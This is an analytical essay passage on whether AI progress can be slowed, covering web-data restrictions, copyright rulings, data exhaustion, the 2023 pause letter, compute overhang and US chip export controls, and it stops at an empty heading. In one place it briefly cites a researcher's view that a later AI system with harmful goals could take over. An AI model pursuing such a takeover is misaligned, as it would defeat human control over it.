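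Blocking has become harder to ignore since July 2025, when Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of the web, began stopping AI training crawlers by default on all new domains. Its system can refuse a crawler's request, whereas a crawler can ignore a robots.txt file. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says the resulting scarcity of content gave publishers leverage, and counts more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Cloudflare profits from this market, so its account may be flattering, but a licence does let training continue at a price. According to Cloudflare, Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a publisher that wants to appear in Google's search results has difficulty keeping its content out of Google's AI products. Blocking other crawlers may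 also reduce a publisher's traffic. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

The restrictions also came late. Common Crawl follows a site's restrictions at the time it visits, but keeps the copies it made earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 per cent of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages. They also found that the educational quality of newer web text had improved slightly rather than declined.

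*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether withholding text hurts a model. The researchers removed every document in the FineWeb-Edu collection that came from a site barring AI crawlers as of January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8 per cent. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5 per cent and the second 42.8. When they also removed the text of 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6. Much of what the newspapers had reported was available elsewhere, and some sites had republished their articles. Removing text did hurt performance in medicine, where a few big publishers hold a lot of the best text, and the reduced model was worse at spotting claims that someone had altered to be false.

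These were small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and each trained on only 100 billion tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the missing text was easy to replace with other text, but not what happens to a developer that needs all the text it can get. A rough calculation helps with that. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, losing 8 per cent of the available text sets a developer back by

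log(1 ÷ 0.92) ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 0.09 years,

or about a month. Losing half of it, as might have happened if developers had obeyed every website's terms of service, sets them back by nine months. Losing 90 per cent costs two and a half years. The calculation treats all text as equally useful, which is wrong in both directions, since some of the missing text is junk and some of it, such as medical research, is unusually good. It also assumes that developers can't get more out of the text they still have.

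### What the courts have done

Unlike robots.txt, copyright law could in principle force companies to limit what they train on, because a court can make a company pay or stop. Copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits over AI training in the United States. The main legal question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California issued early rulings on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that companies may train on books they have bought legally but may not rely on pirated copies, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) recounts. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other judge ruled for Meta, largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that its models harmed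 the market for their books. Both decisions depended on the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, so neither settled the question for other companies.

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated books and agreed that August to settle for $1.5 billion. A new judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, before fees and costs, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of these works for training, but kept any claims about what its models produce or its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Several objectors have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

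The settlement penalised Anthropic for how it had obtained the books, but Alsup's ruling allowed it to keep training on books it bought. Had the case gone to trial, damages could have reached $150,000 per work, a theoretical maximum of about $72 billion for this many works. An award near that size would have seriously threatened one of the leading developers, but its rivals would have kept going.

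Copyright litigation shut down one AI developer. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using its summaries of court opinions to train a competing legal search engine, and Ross closed its platform the next year, citing the cost of the case. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), an appeals court confirmed in September 2026 that Ross's copying was not fair use, the first such ruling on AI training by an American appeals court. Ross was a small company copying a direct competitor's work, and its product did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court took care to distinguish the case from generative AI cases, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in those cases soon.

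A larger group of cases against OpenAI was undecided in November 2026. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that argues training is fair use, calls them the most important opportunity yet to resolve the issue. A loss for OpenAI could still make training on copyrighted text much more expensive.

### Running out of text

Even if no one withholds anything, the supply of human writing is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the useful stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. They projected that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on more text than is ideal for the models' size. In a 2022 version of the forecast, high-quality text ran out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reported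 that the researchers moved this to a later date partly because developers had learned to reuse data.

It is now late 2026, the start of the forecast range, and the largest training sets in the table are about an eighth of the estimated stock. If they had kept growing 2.5-fold a year after Qwen3, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. DeepSeek's newest model used slightly less text than Qwen3, which could mean that good text is getting scarce, or only that DeepSeek had better uses for its compute. There is no sign yet that a shortage is slowing progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026. Part of that may come from using more text, but a company that had run short would more likely see its loss fall more slowly.

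The forecast was about a stock of text, and Villalobos and colleagues named synthetic data, learning from other data-rich fields and more efficient use of data as ways AI could keep improving after developers had used it all. Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. A developer might use a model to rewrite one good explanation in several styles, or to invent thousands of practice tasks and attempt them, keeping only the attempts that pass a check. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes large-scale production of synthetic examples of a model using software tools, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, less than half as many as were used for Qwen3, which came out three months earlier.

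Checking a model's output before training on it matters because the model can otherwise pick up its own mistakes. DeepSeek removed mass-produced machine text from its web data, according to The Decoder, even though it relies heavily on its own models' output later in training. Reinforcement learning has the check built in. A few thousand hard problems can yield millions of attempts, and the correct ones teach the model things that may not appear anywhere in its training text. This works best in maths and programming, where computers can mark the answers, and is harder to apply to history or medicine. It also starts from a model trained on human writing, so developers still need a large body of human text, but they don't need it to keep growing at the old rate.

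### Who could have held the data back

The first premise of the inevitability argument is mostly true for data. Most of the text was freely available, and the people who might have restricted it each controlled only a small part or had no reason to act in time.

Individual writers and websites had very little power to slow AI developers. The thousands of sites that restricted access after 2023 removed only enough text to delay a developer by about a month, by the calculation above, and archives already held their older pages. Owners of text that is hard to replace, such as medical publishers, could have delayed particular skills for longer.

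Common Crawl was the closest thing to a single point of control. Baack writes that generative AI in its current form would probably not be possible without it. If its handful of employees had closed the archive or forbidden AI training in 2019, GPT-3 might have arrived later. The delay would probably have been short, because Google and Microsoft already had copies of much of the web for their search engines, and any company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to run a crawler. Universities and start-ups would have suffered more. But before GPT-3 existed, few people would have seen a reason to close a free public archive.

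Legislatures and courts could have done the most. A rule in force by about 2020 that required developers to get permission before training on anyone's work would have put the use of at least half of the text in legal doubt and forced companies to negotiate with millions of owners. That might have delayed the leading American models by a year or more, though this is a guess. Developers could have fallen back on text that is free to use. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of such text, says Anthropic already uses it. Companies in countries without such a rule could have continued as before. Violations would have been hard to detect because developers can keep their sources secret. DeepSeek, for example, says it trains on public internet data and licensed data but does not name the datasets.

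Such a rule would do less today. Developers already have the text on their own servers, and they produce a growing share of their training data themselves, in the form of tasks and solutions. Outsiders can't withhold that data. The companies could choose to make less of it, or a government could require them to, but either would be a direct decision about how fast to develop AI.

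## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

Until late 2022, even people who feared that AI might destroy humanity seldom argued for developing it more slowly. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) urged them to consider it. According to Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, the AI safety community had spent about fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence and found this very hard, yet refused to consider not building one because that would mean coordinating many people. In research on making AI do what its developers intend, she wrote, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts". Slowing AI down is also very difficult, but she saw no good reason to think it was much harder than making a superintelligence safe on the first attempt.

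Grace suspected that people were thinking in all-or-nothing terms, dismissing a delay if it couldn't last forever and a regulation if it would miss some dangerous projects. She also thought that economic pressure was weaker than people assume. Her example was vaccines against strep A, a disease that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines for about three decades. She thought even a couple of extra years would be valuable, because safety research would continue and both public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly.

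She also did not think coordination always requires a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to, and if AI were clearly deadly to whoever built it, good information would prevent much of its development. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this. Some of those leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026.

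### Is it an arms race?

The third premise is that someone else always takes the place of whoever holds back. Grace replies with three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. In the first, an ordinary arms race, a player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In the second, if anyone builds, both players lose 10 units because everything is destroyed. The third game has a 50 per cent chance of destruction, so its payoffs are averages of those in the first two. The table shows what one player gains or loses.

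| Game | Rival holds back: build / hold back | Rival builds: build / hold back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 / 0 | −1 / −10 | Always build |
| Certain destruction | −11 / 0 | −11 / −10 | Never build |
| 50% chance of destruction | −1 / 0 | −6 / −10 | Do what the rival does |

Grace made up these numbers to show that AI need not be an arms race, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the chance of destruction is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is better than holding back when p is below 45 per cent. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. With these payoffs, that researcher is in an ordinary arms race. But most people would consider extinction far worse than losing to a rival. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8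 per cent, and the same researcher may be better off holding back if the rival does.

If the rival is certain to build, however, building remains the better choice until the chance of destruction reaches 90 per cent, no matter how bad destruction would be. This is because the game gives the same chance of destruction whether one player builds or both do. Between the two thresholds, each player wants to hold back only if the other will, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they can check on each other. Grace's games therefore weaken the second and third premises of the inevitability argument but not the fourth, which is about enforcement and checking.

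She also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and safety work partly helps the rival too. In one version, the rival puts everything into speed, and an unsafe AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The best strategy is still to put everything into safety. This guarantees losing the race, but it raises the safety of the rival's winning system to half the possible maximum. Grace doesn't trust this model much either, and says only that the case for racing is far from obvious. She concluded that slowing AI is probably a good idea and certainly worth thinking about.

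### What the letter asked for

Three months later, the idea reached a much larger audience. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, and its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

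During the pause, companies could keep using and selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue. Developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the compute they used for new models, and the letter said that point had come.

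The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the compute in a training run as one possible test. The institute also conceded that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months. It responded to the fear that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

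More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and the total passed 27,000 by early May. They included two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, as did several researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Pranksters added some fake signatures, which the institute blamed on people sharing the letter before it was ready. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not among the prominent signatories the institute listed.

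Some critics thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Others, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, said the letter exaggerated what language models could do and drew attention away from the harm they were already causing.

### What the companies did

No company announced a pause, and Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) described the letter's effect as "more like a firing gun". But by the account of its chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI, the letter's most obvious target, did roughly what the signatories asked, for its own reasons. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). In May he told a Senate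 hearing, under oath, that it had no plans to start in the next six months. OpenAI kept improving and selling products based on GPT-4, which the letter allowed, and did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

Google did not pause. In April it merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind, and in May Google (2023) announced that Gemini, its next-generation model, was "still in training". It presented the finished model in December and reported slightly better results than GPT-4's on most standard tests.

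Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Both models were weaker than GPT-4 on most tests, so neither release broke the letter's terms. Microsoft was adding OpenAI's models to its own products during this time.

Gemini is thus the only model clearly above the letter's limit that is known to have been in training during those six months. If every company had complied, Gemini would probably have arrived several months later, but it was only a little better than GPT-4. Even if the letter had succeeded, it might have delayed the most advanced capabilities very little.

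Musk was already preparing to compete with OpenAI when he signed. A business filing shows that his X.AI Corporation was founded on 9 March, weeks before he joined the call for a pause, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company*. He had reportedly bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter, and the Financial Times reported that he was hiring researchers and seeking investors, as Silicon Republic noted. A new company loses nothing from a ban on exceeding GPT-4 and gains time to catch up. Stability AI, whose chief executive Emad Mostaque had signed, released language models in April. They were far smaller than GPT-4, so the letter's terms allowed them too.

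Another signatory, the investor Ian Hogarth, became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce that June. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had also signed, testified beside Altman in the Senate and said that he supported the spirit of the letter rather than its literal demand. He wanted companies to stop releasing models to a hundred million people without outside review, but did not think a pause in training was realistic.

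### Compute overhang

If companies stop training larger models during a pause but keep buying chips, they can make a sudden jump in model size when it ends. The accumulated computing power is called a compute overhang. Companies can use the chips to serve customers during the pause, then switch them to training.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 1 unit of compute and the chips available for such a run grow fourfold each year. Some important capability needs 16 units, so without a pause it arrives in two years. If everyone stops enlarging their training runs for six months, the delay depends on how the supply of chips changes during the pause.

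| Chips during the pause | Largest run possible afterwards | Capability arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 4-fold a year | 2 units | 2 years | None |
| Grow 2-fold a year | 1.4 units | 2 years 3 months | 3 months |
| Stop growing | 1 unit | 2 years 6 months | 6 months |

In the first row, developers return to the path they would have followed without the pause as soon as it ends. In the last row, they resume where they stopped, so the whole delay remains. It might also remain if revenue from each model has to fund the next, or if researchers have to study one model before they can build a larger one. Lifting the limit gradually can preserve the delay too. If the largest permitted training run starts at 1 unit when the pause ends and grows 4-fold a year, the capability arrives six months late, no matter how many chips companies have stockpiled.

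A pause also delays anything that would have arrived during it. A capability that needs only 1.5 units would arrive in three and a half months without the pause, so even in the first row the pause delays it by at least two and a half months.

A six-month pause is especially likely to fall in the first row, because companies order chips and data centres long in advance and would have little reason to cancel. A pause of several years would probably reduce orders, since companies would have less use for the chips. If orders didn't fall, the overhang would be much larger. After three years of 4-fold annual growth, developers could jump to a run 64 times the size of the last one.

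Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised this objection in response to Grace's essay, though he worried more about the danger of the jump than about the lost delay. In his view, slowing AI makes it easier for a later system with harmful goals to take over, because both chips and algorithms will have improved by the time someone builds it. A limit on training runs does not prevent the overhang from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six months of research lets the same chips do 1.7 times as much. Together with the doubling in the first row, that is a 3.5-fold jump in effective compute.

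One reply is that the size of the jump depends on how the pause ends. Regulators could limit chips as well as training, or raise the training limit in steps and test the models at each one. Neither measure deals fully with improved algorithms, though smaller steps would give researchers some warning of what the algorithms could do. The pause also gives safety researchers time. Whether that outweighs the larger jump depends on how much they can learn from existing models. Grace had considered a related argument, that pushing ahead now leaves less room for a spurt later and gives people longer to study systems that are nearly dangerous. She thought it plausible but found no decisive analysis for or against it.

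Shah's other objection was that efforts to slow AI tend to slow the most careful companies the most. Public concern might lead to compute limits that cover companies with AGI safety teams but miss others that dismiss the idea of AGI and say they are only building powerful tools. This is a serious problem for voluntary pauses and public shaming, which work best on people who already care. A legal limit on the size of training runs would apply no matter what a company called its product, but only in countries that enforced it.

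The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have created a small overhang, since frontier training compute grows a little more than 2-fold in six months at recent rates. This is a reason to expect little lasting delay, but a jump of that size also would not have made the pause very dangerous.

### Why nobody paused

Several senators at the hearing in May took the failure as proof that a pause was impossible. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Cory Booker said that nobody would pause because "This thing is a race", and Richard Blumenthal said "The world won't wait". The institute thought that companies might privately want a pause but felt unable to stop while their rivals continued.

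Booker's second reason was that no one could enforce a pause. This suggests a different explanation, that the letter failed because of what it left out. It asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, when OpenAI had refused to publish how much compute GPT-4 used. It called on governments to step in, but none had a law or agency ready to do so. It also gave companies no way to promise that they would stop if their competitors did, the promise Grace's third game calls for. And most signatories had no large training run to stop, whereas the biologists who called for the gene-splicing moratorium in 1974 were giving up their own experiments.

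The pause was to begin immediately, without a trigger, and end after six months, whether or not anyone had finished the safety rules. Altman objected to this at the hearing, asking whether companies would then pause for another six months. He argued for safety standards that a model must meet before training, rather than "a calendar clock pause". He expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it didn't understand and need to stop, but said it had not yet found anything that worrying.

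The evidence from 2023 doesn't fully distinguish between the two explanations, because the lack of enforcement could itself be a sign that governments will never agree to any. But the letter was a poor test of whether slowing is possible. Tegmark told Semafor that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). OpenAI's case also suggests that competition was not the only obstacle. The company had no plans to train a larger model for at least six months, so it could have offered to join a pause with little disruption, but Altman still argued against one.

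### From six months to a prohibition

Tegmark counted the letter as a success because it started the conversation he wanted. Its influence is easy to trace in Congress, where Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness at the May hearing whether companies should pause for six months. Hardly anyone in Congress would have asked that a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) also cites White House meetings, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and polls showing wide public concern.

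Much of this would probably have happened anyway. The European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, had made AI a political subject before the letter appeared. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called these "not nearly up to the task". He hoped for American legislation in 2024, but Congress passed none. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, countries including China signed a declaration on the risks but did not agree to slow down. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" and said it had damaged its supporters' credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need.

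The letter also helped turn a worry among researchers into a public campaign. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office that May. A year later its supporters demonstrated in 13 countries. PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Its protests have mostly been small, and no company has stopped a training run because of them.

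In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, soon counted more than 50,000 signatories. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by people from outside technology, including Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the Trump ally Steve Bannon.

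The prohibition is strictly speaking a pause, because it sets conditions for resuming, though it could last for decades. Those conditions answer Altman's complaint about tying a pause to the calendar. The prohibition also does not require halting all larger models at once, since companies could keep improving AI as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. But that limit is harder to apply than the one in 2023. GPT-4 already existed, so a regulator could have used its training compute as a rough ceiling, whereas nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs or can reliably tell in advance whether a training run will produce one. The statement did not name anyone to judge when scientists had reached a consensus, or to stop a company that went ahead without one.

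## American controls on chips sold to China

When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the American government was already using export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. This is the clearest case of a government deliberately slowing AI development, although it targets a rival's development rather than its own. Chinese companies can still train models with whatever chips they have, so the controls slow their work but don't pause or ban it.

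### Why chips are a point of control

Text is easy to copy, and algorithms spread through papers and researchers who change jobs, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make good ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers use but owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all the fast memory that sits beside them.

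To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese chipmakers use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims a say in who can buy any chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology. Every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule reaches factories in Taiwan. American chipmakers also depend on China. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials they buy originates in China, which also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.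 China is still more exposed than the United States to a break in the supply chain, according to research summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes. The limits on chips depended on how fast a chip calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department restricted those two chips as well, and Nvidia responded with a much weaker chip, the H20. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model behind its breakthrough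 in early 2025.

In December 2024 the department targeted China's own chip industry by tightening the rules on chipmaking equipment and adding 140 organisations to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American technology. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the stated aim was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips.

Policy then changed direction several times in a year. In its last full week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April but let them resume in July, and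 in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop them from getting around the shipping restrictions this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation.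 Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A frontier training run may use 10,000 or more.

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies operating there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

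More restrictions may follow. On 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) also expect legislation on remote access and chipmaking equipment.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a rough guide to China's position. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December the highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI uses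 a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Government testers have found somewhat larger gaps. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a six-month-old OpenAI model. In cybersecurity it matched a four-month-old Anthropic model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

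The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be more accurate.

None of these figures measures how much the controls have delayed Chinese companies, because nobody knows how far behind those companies would be if they could buy all the chips they wanted. They were already behind before October 2022. The controls explain the whole gap if Chinese companies would otherwise have caught up by now, and none of it if they would have been six months behind anyway. The narrowing that AISI measured could mean that the controls are failing, or that only the controls have kept China from catching up completely.

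A company can fall six months behind the frontier for reasons unrelated to export controls. Amazon has no trouble getting chips, yet Raschka puts its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

Benchmarks also do not capture some of the harm a chip shortage does. They measure how good a model's answers are, but a company with few chips may have an excellent model and be unable to run many copies of it for customers or for its own experiments. All these comparisons also use public models, although American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

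### Ways around the controls

Smuggling is one way around the controls. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At a guessed price of $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips, enough for a large training run. Nanos and colleagues give a much higher total for all routes. They say restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

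Renting chips abroad was usually legal until November 2026, and it involved no smuggled goods for customs officers to find. Another method, distillation, means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found developers using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Distillation saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the search that produced the good answers.

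Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The controls may have encouraged this efficiency, and they have given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers. According to a report covered in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026), the restrictions helped China fix weak points in its supply chain.

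### What Chinese companies say

Chinese developers often say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to next-generation research.

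*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. They also said Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source attributed this partly to better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

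The Chinese companies' statements about shortages deserve some weight, because the companies gain nothing by telling Washington that its controls work, and admitting to a shortage can put off investors and customers. But a company that is behind also has a motive to blame a shortage. Moonshot's statement is a forecast about a complete loss of access, which may never happen.

If the forecast is right, Moonshot's average lag would grow even if each new model arrived as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until its successor arrives. A company that starts each cycle two months behind and releases every six months is between two and eight months behind, with an average of five. If it releases every twelve months, the average is eight. The longer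 interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, and more if the models are also worse when they arrive.

### Turning a compute gap into a delay

Compute is a better place to look for the effect of the controls than benchmark scores, because it is what the controls restrict. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a ratio of about seven to one. Suppose that the largest training runs in the two countries differ by the same ratio, and that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, with 5-fold growth in training compute and a 3-fold gain from algorithms. China then reaches any given level

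log 7 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.7 years

after the United States, or a little under nine months. Most of the measured gaps are smaller, as one would expect if distillation and overseas rental help Chinese companies catch up.

Only part of those nine months is due to the controls, since American companies have more money and would probably have bought more chips anyway. The controls account for five or six months if China would otherwise have had half as much compute as the United States, and about two and a half months if it would have had a quarter as much.

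Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates what stricter enforcement would add to the American advantage. In one scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it cracks down on rental and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200. The crackdown raises the advantage in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030 the result depends on how many chips China makes for itself. The table converts Rhodium's ratios into delays, using the growth rate above and a slower one.

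| Year and Chinese chip production | US advantage if rental continues | US advantage after a crackdown | Extra delay at 15-fold growth | Extra delay at 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 3 months | 5 months |
| 2030, weak production | 5-fold | 17-fold | 5 months | 9 months |
| 2030, strong production | 3-fold | 5-fold | 2 months | 4 months |

These delays are short because AI is improving fast. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a country that loses half its chips falls only three months behind where it would have been. The calculation leaves out distillation, which would shorten the delays. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will soon do much of the research themselves, in which case the country with more chips could pull further ahead every month.

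So far the controls have probably delayed Chinese models by months, not years. They may not have delayed AGI at all, because China is not in the lead and slowing it doesn't slow whoever is. TSMC's capacity is limited, so the chips that Nvidia can't sell to Chinese companies mostly go to other buyers, often American competitors. The Business Times reported that after the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. If American companies get more chips, or get them more cheaply, the controls could even bring AGI slightly closer.

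### Can someone else always take the leader's place?

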